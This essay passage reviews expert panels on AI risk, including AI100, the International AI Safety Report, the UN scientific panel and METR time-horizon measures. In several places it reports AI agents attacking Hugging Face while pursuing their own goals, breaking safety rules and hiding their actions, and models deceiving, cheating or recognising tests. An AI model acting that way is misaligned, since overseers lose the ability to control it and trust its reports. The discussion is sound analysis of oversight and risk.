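In 2014, Horvitz proposed that new panels repeat the exercise for at least a hundred years. His founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), traces the idea to the AAAI panel. Stanford University hosts the study, known as AI100. A standing committee oversees it and commissions a study panel to do the work, as Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) describes for the latest report. A report has appeared about every five years.

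Four of the first seven committee members (Horvitz, Barbara Grosz, Alan Mackworth and Tom Mitchell) had been on the AAAI panel. So had McIlraith, who now chairs the committee, according to AI100.

| Report | Study panel | On long-term risk |
|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) | 17 members, chaired by Peter Stone | No cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind |
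| *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) | 17 members, chaired by Michael Littman | The chapter on pressing dangers is mostly about present harms, such as disinformation and unfair decisions in courts and medicine |
| *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) | 12 members, chaired by Michael Wooldridge | Risks that once seemed like science fiction are emerging |

The 2016 panel included an economist, Erik Brynjolfsson, and a legal scholar, Ryan Calo, but most members were computer scientists and five had been on the AAAI panel. The committee had asked them to concentrate on a typical North American city up to 2030. This request probably affected the panel's conclusion as much as its membership did, because a panel that looks 14 years ahead has little reason to discuss a danger it expects in 2060. The conclusion also ruled out only an "imminent" threat, so someone who thought that AI might well kill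 everyone in the second half of the century could have accepted it, as could someone who found that idea absurd.

About half of the 2021 panel came from outside computer science, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the philosopher Shannon Vallor, the sociologist Karen Levy, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who studies military technology. Littman welcomed that people from many areas now counted as AI experts (Brown University, 2021).

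This wider membership still tended to exclude people who think AI is overrated, whatever their field. The report, republished under Stanford University's name, describes its authors as insiders whose main professional activity is creating AI algorithms or studying their influence on society. A labour economist who specialises in AI could join such a panel, but one who considers AI a minor influence on the labour market would probably have specialised in something else.

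Adding these fields did not make the panel more worried about catastrophe. Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils* emphasises everyday applications and the ways people were already abusing AI. One would expect this emphasis from a panel with more specialists in law, fairness and social institutions. But companies and governments had also begun to use AI much more widely since 2016, so the panel's membership can't explain the whole change in emphasis.

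The third report appeared on November 10, 2026. Its panel included the AI researchers Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel thinks that AI developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for the largest models has become too expensive. It expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time for AI systems to reason. It also reports that AI's economic impact does not yet show up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns.

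The panel notes that even in 2021, few people predicted the state of AI in 2026, and it expects the next five years to be just as surprising if the pace continues. It warns that its report will already be out of date when people read it.

### AAAI's 2025 panel and its survey

AAAI set up another presidential panel in 2024, chaired by its then president, Francesca Rossi. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), the panel consisted of 24 experienced AI researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025. The 17 topics in the report by AAAI (2025) show how much the field's interests had grown since 2009. They include AI agents, sustainability, AGI, geopolitics, and research outside the AI community. But AI researchers were again the ones judging these subjects.

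This time the panel also surveyed the wider community and got 475 responses. About 67% of respondents were academics and 53% were in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Another 19% worked for companies. van der Weij, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, gives two of the results:

- 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.
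- 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23% preferred the direct pursuit.

The first result depends on what counts as a current approach. Developers have since relied more on training systems to reason and on giving them more computing power while they answer. If AGI arrives that way, some of the 76% will say they were right because the method had changed, and their critics will say it was an improved version of the same method. The question would have been more useful if it had included a date and a test, as the LEAP surveys do.

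The mix of respondents also matters. Academics can rarely afford to train the largest models, so they may know less than company researchers about what the next one will do. But company researchers have a financial reason to believe that scaling will work. Neither group is clearly more reliable, so it would help to compare their answers before combining them.

The two options in the second result are compatible, because a person could want AGI as long as its developers kept the risks acceptable. The result therefore doesn't show that 77% opposed AGI.

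### A report based on workshops with over 300 people

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by scientists who had built the first atomic bombs, held workshops with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI systems. More than 300 people attended the workshops, which covered AI's role in biosecurity, cyberattacks, nuclear risk and the military. The Federation's resulting report, *Converging Risks* (2026), represents only its authors' views, not those of the participants or the Future of Life Institute, which funded it.

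The authors note that the fields start from different concerns. National security officials think about strategic stability, biosecurity experts ask whether AI makes misuse easier, economic officials think about productivity, and civil society groups may care most about jobs or civil rights. They also divide opinions about AI into three camps. In the "mirage" view, AI is overhyped and the dangers include fraud, wasted investment and premature use. The "normal technology" view resembles Kapoor and Narayanan's. In the "autonomous power" view, today's systems may lead to superhuman ones that people can't control.

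To bring the fields together, the authors use a formula that is common in national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Risk can be calculated by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. A terrorist group's abilities are part of the threat, a hospital's weak computer security is a vulnerability, and the deaths from an attack are the consequence. AI can increase all three. If it raised each by half, the risk would be about 3.4 times as large (1.5³). Specialists in different fields can work on different factors, but the formula fits some dangers better than others. The paper points out that weak oversight of a very powerful AI is a vulnerability that could turn the AI itself into a threat, so threat and vulnerability are no longer separate factors.

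They also suggest five questions to ask about any policy proposal. One is what evidence would count for or against the risk it addresses, which is close to asking for a crux. Another is whether that evidence will arrive early enough for a government to change course. The participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030, but an answer in 2030 is of little use to an official who has to decide in 2027.

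The authors largely set aside the "mirage" view because they think the other two views show the global risks more clearly. This is reasonable for a report on weapons and pandemics, and the "normal technology" view already covers unreliable systems that people trust too much. Still, six months later the AI100 panel included fears of a financial bubble among its 12 main points and wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way". The two groups had different tasks, but their reports give readers rather different ideas of what could go wrong.

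### What everyone can sign

A panel's membership determines which knowledge and concerns enter the discussion, but its final text also depends on how many people have to accept it. If each member independently has a 95% chance of accepting a particular sentence, the chance that everyone accepts it is 54% with 12 members and 28% with 25. If each member's chance is only 80%, the chance that all 12 members accept it is 7%.

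Real panels rewrite sentences until the objections stop, rather than just voting on them. The easiest way to do that is usually to remove whatever people object to, such as a number, a date or a ranking. So adding a security scholar and a sociologist to a panel of computer scientists may leave fewer strong statements that everyone accepts, even though it gives the panel more knowledge.

In Smith's version, one of the AI100 panel's 12 points in 2026 begins "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and adds that existing ethical concerns need ever more attention. Researchers who worry most about losing control of AI can accept this sentence, and so can those who consider discrimination and surveillance more urgent. But these two groups have argued for years about which problems deserve more money and attention, and the sentence doesn't help a government decide which problems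 to put first. Some of the vagueness may come from summarising a long report in 12 points.

The Federation of American Scientists avoided this difficulty by not asking its participants to sign anything. It could therefore describe three opposing camps plainly and say which two it would use, but it can't claim that 300 experts support its recommendations. A panel could get some of both advantages, openness about disagreement and expert support, by collecting its members' probability estimates privately before it starts writing and publishing the range next to the agreed text.

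### The case for panels

People with different expectations can still agree on what to do. The 2009 panel doubted that anyone would lose control of AI on a large scale, but it recommended research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, which people who were much more worried would also have wanted. A survey that asked the same 25 people only for a probability would have produced a low estimate and missed this recommendation. The Federation of American Scientists likewise looked for policies that would be useful in several possible futures, such as better testing of AI systems and more technical expertise in government.

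Panels can also draw attention to a subject that scientists have avoided. In 2009 an AI researcher who talked about an intelligence explosion risked looking foolish. A study by the field's own association made the topic easier to discuss, even though the panel was skeptical. Governments, which now commission panels too, can use such reports as a starting point without having to judge each scientist's reputation.

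AI100 also has the advantage of returning to the same questions every five years. The 2026 panel had to compare developments since 2021 with earlier panels' assessments, which makes mistakes harder to forget. But the comparison tests the panels' foresight only if each panel writes down what it expects in a form the next one can check.

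## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Governments have also begun to ask panels of scientists about AI. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, they agreed to support an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired every edition. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio now co-chairs. Both the report and the panel have to describe experts' disagreements to officials in many countries, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has done for more than thirty years.

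### Who writes the safety report

The first version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), was an interim report with 75 contributors. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), had more than 100. All three summarise research on general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, and none recommends policies.

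A team of just over 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A complete draft then went to an advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society groups. The writers decided which comments to accept.

Governments nominate the advisory panel. For 2026, its members came from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. For earlier editions, members included researchers, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials, such as Juha Heikkilä of the European AI Office. The United States had a nominee in 2024 and 2025 but does not appear on the 2026 list. Governments can influence the text through these advisers but don't vote on it.

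The reviewers also included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which have an interest in how the report describes the risks of their systems.

The International AI Safety Report can cite research that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for peer review. Its writers look for work that makes an original contribution, deals fairly with earlier research and objections, explains its methods and limitations, and has influenced other scientists. The last criterion favours ideas that researchers already take seriously. In the reference list, an asterisk marks publications by AI companies and preprints at least half of whose authors work at such companies.

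The contributor lists give employers but not disciplines. Many of the writers work in computer science or AI policy. The senior advisers come from a wider range of fields and include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, the political scientist Helen Margetts and the lawyer Lee Tiedrich.

The contributors also have very different expectations about AI. Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", helped write the 2026 edition. Narayanan advised on it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have long warned about losing control of AI. Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", reviewed it informally. The AAAI panel of 2009 had no comparable range of views on long-term risk.

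### Keeping up with the technology

The first full edition covers evidence gathered up to 5 December 2024. Before it came out the following month, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had done well on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including him, had recently thought out of reach.

The team now publishes shorter updates between editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out in October and covers new capabilities and their implications for risk. In it, Bengio writes that significant changes can happen within months or even weeks. The second update, on safeguards, followed a month later. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* reports that the number of companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but that nobody knows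 how well the frameworks work.

The 2026 edition also covers fewer subjects. It concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues wanted it to complement the broader work of the UN panel.

### How the wording of a disagreement changed

All the editions discuss "loss of control", which broadly means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The table compares how the editions describe experts' views.

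| Edition | How likely is loss of control? | Could current systems cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Experts disagree about how plausible it is and when it might happen | No, by "broad consensus" |
| January 2025 | Some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and some give it a modest likelihood but worry about its severity | No, by "broad consensus" |
| February 2026 | Some consider it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention because it could be so severe | No, but they show "early signs" of the necessary abilities |

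The 2025 wording was the most informative about likelihood. Under that wording, someone who puts the chance of losing control at 60% would belong to a different group from someone who puts it at 3%. The 2026 wording groups them together, so readers no longer learn that some experts consider the outcome likely. Nothing in the text suggests that these experts had changed their minds, so the editors may only have wanted a shorter sentence. The 2026 executive summary doesn't mention the disagreement about likelihood, so an official has to turn to the section on loss of control to find it.

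Other parts of the discussion became more precise. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions: what AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and where people will deploy them. They also describe much more evidence. For example, AI models now regularly recognise that they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable.

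The International AI Safety Report could also say more by making statements conditional. The 2025 edition says that if AI progress is extremely rapid, nobody can rule out that systems will gain the abilities needed for loss of control within several years, but that this is unlikely if progress is slower. People who disagree about the speed of progress can accept both claims.

The wording on jobs changed in the opposite direction. In 2024 and 2025, the writers reported that "many economists" expected new jobs to offset losses from AI, perhaps completely. In 2026, they wrote that "some" expected this, while others argued that automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. The writers didn't report how many economists held each view, so readers can't tell whether economists had become more worried or the writers had found a fairer description.

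Members of the advisory panel could record their objections in the interim report. Bengio and the organisers tried to reach a consensus with them, and a page called "Differing views" listed any objections that remained. Only Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member, recorded one there. The contents pages of the two later editions don't list such a page.

### Why the report gives few probabilities

None of the editions' summaries gives a probability of losing control of AI. Bengio explains in the 2025 edition that scientists have not yet reached a consensus on the risks of advanced AI, so the writers often describe the state of the debate rather than give "confident views".

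This is a good reason not to publish a single probability. But as with the academic panels, publishing the range of the contributors' private estimates would at least show readers whether "likely enough to deserve attention" meant 1% or 50%.

The 2026 edition partly quantifies its outlook for AI capabilities. It includes forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to accelerating progress.

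### The UN panel

The UN panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Under General Assembly resolution 79/325, the Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve as individuals, and no more than two can have the same nationality or employer. The resolution also calls for a mix of disciplines. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

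The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the report covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights, culture and child safety. Its main warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio says that science can't guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa argues that the forces driving AI forward will not deliver its benefits. The next annual report is due before a second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

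In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a shorter brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It gives two explanations. The simpler is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying is that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it warns against treating uncertainty about one as evidence that AI will remain controllable.

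Seven months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. The two publications seem to conflict because they define the term differently. The safety report's definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, while the UN panel's requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People did stop the agents in this case, so it was not a loss of control under the safety report's definition, though it may have been under the UN panel's. Any comparison of how worried the two bodies are needs to account for this difference.

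A definition can also be contentious when the experts agree on it. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it. This omission is hard to reconcile with a passage in the same report that attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. Salvaggio argues that the panel tried to be neutral but made a political choice, which could make it easier for policymakers to overlook the companies responsible.

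### Comparison with the climate panel

The table shows the main differences between the two AI bodies and the IPCC.

| | AI Safety Report | UN AI panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Just over 30 writers in 2026 | 40 members | Hundreds of scientists |
| Governments' role in choosing people | They nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints the members | They nominate many of the authors |
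| Governments' role in the wording | Their nominees comment | They do not approve the text | They approve the summary line by line |
| Frequency | About once a year, with updates | Once a year, with briefs | A full assessment every five to seven years |

At the IPCC, scientists write the long report, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence. The scientists can reject changes that contradict the long report. Government approval makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, but it also lets governments remove inconvenient material. In 2014, for example, they cut a summary's figures that grouped countries' emissions by income.

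The IPCC also gives words for likelihood fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. In 2001 the IPCC said it was "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007, and in 2013 said it was "extremely likely" that human influence was the main cause. Readers can therefore see how the scientists' judgment changed, which they can't do with the safety report's sentences on loss of control.

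However, these terms work best when authors can agree on a number. Suppose three of ten experts give loss of control a 70% chance, three give it 5% and four give it 1%. The average is about 23%, which the IPCC would call "unlikely", although three of the experts consider it likely and the other seven consider it very unlikely. When experts are this divided, a range represents their views more accurately than a single term. The IPCC also has a confidence scale, from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and how far experts agree. This scale would be easier to adopt, and the writers could use it to mark which statements about AI rest on a few laboratory experiments.

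The best argument for following the IPCC's model is that governments need a common set of facts before they can negotiate. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations) that such bodies must balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. Oweke cites climate change and biodiversity as evidence that this balance can lead to collective action, and warns that institutions lose authority without it.

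The main argument against using the IPCC's process for AI is that it is too slow. An IPCC assessment takes years, while the first AI safety report needed a correction before it was published. Climate scientists can work slowly because the basic physics doesn't change between reports. They can also measure the atmosphere themselves, whereas AI researchers depend on companies for much of their information. Line-by-line approval would add further delay and could give a veto to governments whose companies lead the field.

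The IPCC is therefore a better model for expressing uncertainty than for writing a report. An annual AI report could define its terms for likelihood and confidence, as the IPCC does, without asking governments to approve each sentence.

### Too alarmist or too cautious?

Seoighe objected in 2024 that the interim report's tone was "excessively negative" and might make policymakers think the outlook was bleak whatever they did, and so make them less likely to act. The interim report had already stressed that people's decisions would determine the future of AI, but the 2025 edition made this point more prominent and warned against fatalism.

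Bengio gives another answer to charges of alarmism in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*. He points out that several concerns had been only theoretical until the past year. This is a fair reply about deception and cheating by AI models, which researchers have now observed, but it doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe is.

In hindsight, parts of the 2026 edition look too cautious. Its evidence stops before December 2025, and it reports that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR's result for the Mythos preview in spring 2026 was about six times as long. Bengio and colleagues also wrote that signs of the abilities needed for loss of control came from laboratory settings, but five months later OpenAI's agents attacked a real company.

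The International AI Safety Report acknowledges this problem, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may choose useless or harmful measures, while those that wait for proof may act too late. When the technology moves this fast, a report that summarises published research will usually lag behind. Governments can allow for the delay by treating the report's account of AI capabilities as a minimum.

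*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes another criticism, that the 2025 edition takes too narrow a view of safety by concentrating on technical ways to reduce risk. The paper points out that a reliable system is not necessarily safe. For example, an AI system that follows every instruction correctly is still dangerous if a hospital gives it the wrong job. The 2026 edition partly answers this criticism with sections on institutions and on how society can withstand accidents, but it covers a narrower set of risks and leaves out other social harms.

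Bengio's statements go much further than the reports. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he called uncontrolled AI an "unprecedented threat" and said that companies had no convincing technical solutions. The reports' mild wording on loss of control, and the inclusion of Kapoor and Narayanan as contributors, suggest that his influence on the reports has limits. But because Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups.

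Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reports that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. Such ties don't show that the panel's findings are wrong, but it could help readers judge them by publishing each member's funding and financial interests alongside its reports.

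## Shared terms and measures that let fields work together

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel both use the term "loss of control" but define it differently. Historians and sociologists of science have studied how people work together even when they understand the same words differently. Their ideas help explain why some shared terms make forecasts about AI easier to combine, while others hide disagreements.

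### Trading without agreeing

A trading zone is a setting in which fields with different theories work together through a limited shared language. The historian of physics Peter Galison took the idea from anthropologists who study trade between cultures. In *Trading with the Enemy*, he points out that two people can swap a salt shaker for a statuette as long as they agree to the swap, even if one considers the statuette sacred and the other just likes how it looks.

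Groups that trade regularly may develop a pidgin, a simplified language with a small vocabulary. If it grows until children can learn it as their first language, linguists call it a creole. Galison sees similar developments in science. Biochemistry, for example, began as an exchange between biology and chemistry and is now a field in its own right.

Galison's main example, described in *Trading Zone*, is the laboratory that MIT set up in 1940 to develop radar. The usual rules for designing circuits failed for radar's microwaves, whose wavelength is about the size of ordinary electrical components. The physicist Julian Schwinger could describe the microwaves with field theory, but the calculations were too complex for everyday design work. Engineers had long modeled complicated devices such as loudspeakers as simple imaginary circuits with the same inputs and outputs. Schwinger worked out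 such "equivalent circuits" for microwave components, so engineers could design radar sets with familiar algebra.

The exchange also changed physics. After the war, Schwinger used the same approach in the quantum theory of electricity and light, keeping what experiments could measure and summarizing the unknown details in a few parameters.

The smallest trading zone that Galison described was a single number. Around 1990, mathematicians and string theorists both counted curves of a certain type on a surface. The string theorists got 317,206,375 and the mathematicians got 2,682,549,425. Neither group understood the other's method, but both could see that the answers conflicted. The mathematicians then found an error in their computer program, and their corrected answer matched the string theorists'. Within a few years, the two groups were writing papers together.

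### A museum that needed trappers and theorists

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) is about a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Annie Alexander, a wealthy amateur naturalist, founded it in 1908 and made the zoologist Joseph Grinnell its director. Grinnell wanted to study how the environment affects evolution, but depended on amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators, who had other goals. Star and Griesemer conclude that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation".

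The museum relied partly on standard methods. Collectors had to record each animal's habitat and time of capture in a fixed format, which they could do without knowing any evolutionary theory. The museum also relied on boundary objects, which several groups use together although each understands them differently. These objects have to be flexible enough to suit each group but stable enough for all of them to recognise.

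Star and Griesemer found four types. The last column of the table adds similar examples from forecasting AI.

| Type | In the museum | In forecasts about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repository: an ordered collection from which each group takes what it needs | The specimens | The list of 24 risks in the 2025 Delphi study |
| Ideal type: a general description that fits no single case exactly | The concept of a species | The scenario of "rapid" AI progress |
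| Coincident boundaries: the same outline with different contents | California, where collectors mapped trails and biologists mapped ecological zones | The year 2030, for which engineers forecast capabilities and economists forecast growth |
| Standardised form | The form that collectors filled in for each animal | A survey question with a fixed definition and date |

Galison distinguishes boundary objects, such as a drawer of stuffed birds, from trading languages, such as equivalent circuits. A trading language also has rules for combining its elements, which let engineers calculate with the circuits.

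### People who can talk to both sides

The sociologist Harry Collins began studying gravitational-wave physicists in the mid-1990s and eventually found that he could join in their technical conversations. He called this ability "interactional expertise", which Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, describe as fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work. In 2000, for example, Collins argued with the director of the LIGO observatory about whether a 40-metre prototype had taught the physicists enough about noise to build detectors 4 kilometres long. But Collins had based his case on the arguments of a dissatisfied LIGO scientist.

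Collins and Evans test interactional expertise with an imitation game, in which a judge questions a practitioner and an outsider and tries to tell them apart. An organiser could test the facilitator of an AI panel this way, with machine learning researchers as judges. Collins and Evans expect this kind of fluency to decay without regular contact with practitioners. A facilitator who learned the vocabulary of AI in 2024 may misunderstand a chart from 2026, so the organiser would need to repeat the test.

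Collins and Evans also worked with Michael Gorman, who studies collaboration in science, to classify trading zones by whether the groups cooperate freely or under coercion and whether they merge into one culture or stay distinct. Biochemistry grew out of free cooperation and became a single culture. The groups in the museum also cooperated freely but stayed distinct. If a law required AI companies to report test results in a regulator's format, the cooperation would be coerced, and a company could fill in the form without accepting the regulator's view of what is dangerous.

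Fields with unequal power can still have a real exchange, though. Theoretical physicists had much more prestige than radio engineers, yet they adopted the engineers' way of calculating.

### METR's time horizon

One of the most widely used shared measures in AI is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then try each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

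odds of success = (h / t)^k

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It had an 80% chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1, on 25-minute tasks, so k was about 0.81. The curve therefore gives it a 94% chance on a five-minute task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour task.

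On November 20, 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's earlier tasks had become too short, and it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon, meaning the length of task models can finish, doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling every seven months, which is about threefold growth a year, compared with about tenfold at the new rate.

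### What each group reads into the number

An engineer can use a model's horizon to decide which jobs to give it. A model with a horizon of 40 hours succeeds at about half of 40-hour jobs, but it is much more reliable on some of them than on others. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. An engineer who learns which jobs the model handles well can therefore get a success rate well above 50% by choosing those jobs.

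Forecasters can extend the trend. Going from a working week to a working month takes about 2.1 doublings, or about eight months at the latest rate and 15 months at the old one. Forecasters can also use the measure in survey questions, as the LEAP panel did.

Policy writers use the time horizon to describe AI's abilities to people who don't know the benchmarks, as the International AI Safety Report did in 2026. The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Readers could easily take a 40-hour horizon to mean that the AI works alone for a week or can replace an employee, but METR rejects both interpretations. AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people, and most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score.

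The November update shows how much the last point matters. METR asked models to design new AI tests, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How exact the number is

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the time horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler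 could not check this with the data.

An error of a factor of 2.3 matters more to an engineer than to a forecaster. A horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92 hours, which is a big difference to an engineer. A forecaster's dates would shift by only about four months, because a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings.

The choice of curve also affects the estimates. In a March note, METR (2026) found that, for recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The uncertainty in the 80% horizon is a particular problem for anyone who needs to know what AI can do reliably.

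Equal steps on METR's chart also do not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

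### Using the same chart to reach different forecasts

People can cooperate by using a shared measure and still make very different forecasts. Suppose two economists both expect AI's time horizon to reach a working month by mid-2027. One thinks that such AI could run most of a company and forecasts growth of 20% a year. The other thinks that human judgment will remain the bottleneck and forecasts 3%. If the horizon reaches a month on schedule, neither has a reason to change their growth forecast.

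Newsroom America reports that Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", welcomed METR's new open-ended tests and said he was not surprised that models fell short on them. He can accept the rising trend on programming tasks and still expect AI to spread slowly, while the "AI 2027" side can expect much faster change from the same trend.

A shared measure can settle a dispute when the two sides predict different values for it. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion thread, one commenter argued that GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against the accelerating trend in "AI 2027", which reached four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter did not expect another model that year to have a horizon eight times GPT-5's. The Mythos preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes, about seven times GPT-5's, in May 2026. So the "AI 2027" trend was too fast, but by months rather than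 years. Both sides could learn from this because the trend specified a number and a date.

### What people mean by "AGI"

"Artificial general intelligence" is usually not defined that precisely. Suppose Dora and Emil both expect AI to do all office work by 2032 and all physical work by 2045. Dora calls the first of these AGI and forecasts 2032, while Emil waits for the second and forecasts 2045. They seem to disagree by 13 years, but they expect the same events at the same times. A third person, Farah, also forecasts 2032 but only means AI that can pass any written exam, so Farah and Dora give the same date while expecting very different capabilities.

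Published forecasts can also differ in what they predict. The LEAP experts gave a median date of 2050 for AI that covers almost all non-physical work, while the AI Futures Project gave 2027 for AI that can replace the best AI researchers. Some of the 23-year gap comes from different beliefs about progress and some from the different milestones, so the gap doesn't measure how much the forecasters disagree.

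The vagueness lets companies, critics and governments start discussing AGI without first agreeing on a definition, much as collectors and biologists could both talk about a species. But the museum also had labelled specimens and fixed forms. In *This is Not a Boundary Object*, Star later complained that people had concentrated on the flexibility of boundary objects and neglected two other components of the idea: the practical arrangements through which groups work together, and the movement between a loose shared version and more precise local ones. By this standard, AGI becomes a useful boundary object only when a project such as LEAP turns it into a precise question and people keep track of which version they are using.

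### Are these concepts too elastic?

Collins and Evans criticise "lite" uses of "trading zone" and "boundary object", in which a writer names the concept as if that explained how people overcame their differences. Almost any meeting between two professions could count as a trading zone, and almost any document they share could count as a boundary object. Interactional expertise has faced a similar objection. *On interactional expertise* argues that Collins stretched the category to put activists, journalists and some science administrators on the same level, which could make the category less valuable.

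Galison would apply the term "trading zone" only to groups with distinct and fairly stable practices. Economists and machine learning researchers meet this condition in their methods but not in their forecasts, which surveys found to differ more within each group than between the two. A shared language would help an economist understand a benchmark, but it might do little to resolve a dispute between two economists.

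### Testing whether a term helps

One way to test whether a shared term works is to describe 20 imaginary AI systems and ask engineers, economists and policy writers which ones count as AGI. If their answers differ, they are not forecasting the same thing. The MTAIR team planned a similar exercise with cards. This is a better test than checking whether the range of forecasts narrows, because a vague word can also make people appear to agree.

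Organisers could also randomly give half of a panel the word "AGI" and the other half a precise definition. Suppose the middle half of the forecasts runs from 2030 to 2060 with the word and from 2040 to 2050 with the definition. Much of the apparent disagreement would then come from panellists understanding "AGI" differently. If the range were instead wider with the definition, those different understandings would have hidden some of the panel's disagreement about timing.

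Another good sign is that people in one field can find mistakes in another field's work, as when the physicists' number led the mathematicians to the error in their program. GATE's "effective compute" could make this possible, because an engineer can dispute the value an economist enters.

The most useful evidence about the time horizon would come from work outside METR's own tasks. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths. An economist who wants to forecast the effect of AI on accountants therefore needs to measure the horizon on accountants' tasks.

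## What the cases share, and why disagreement survives them

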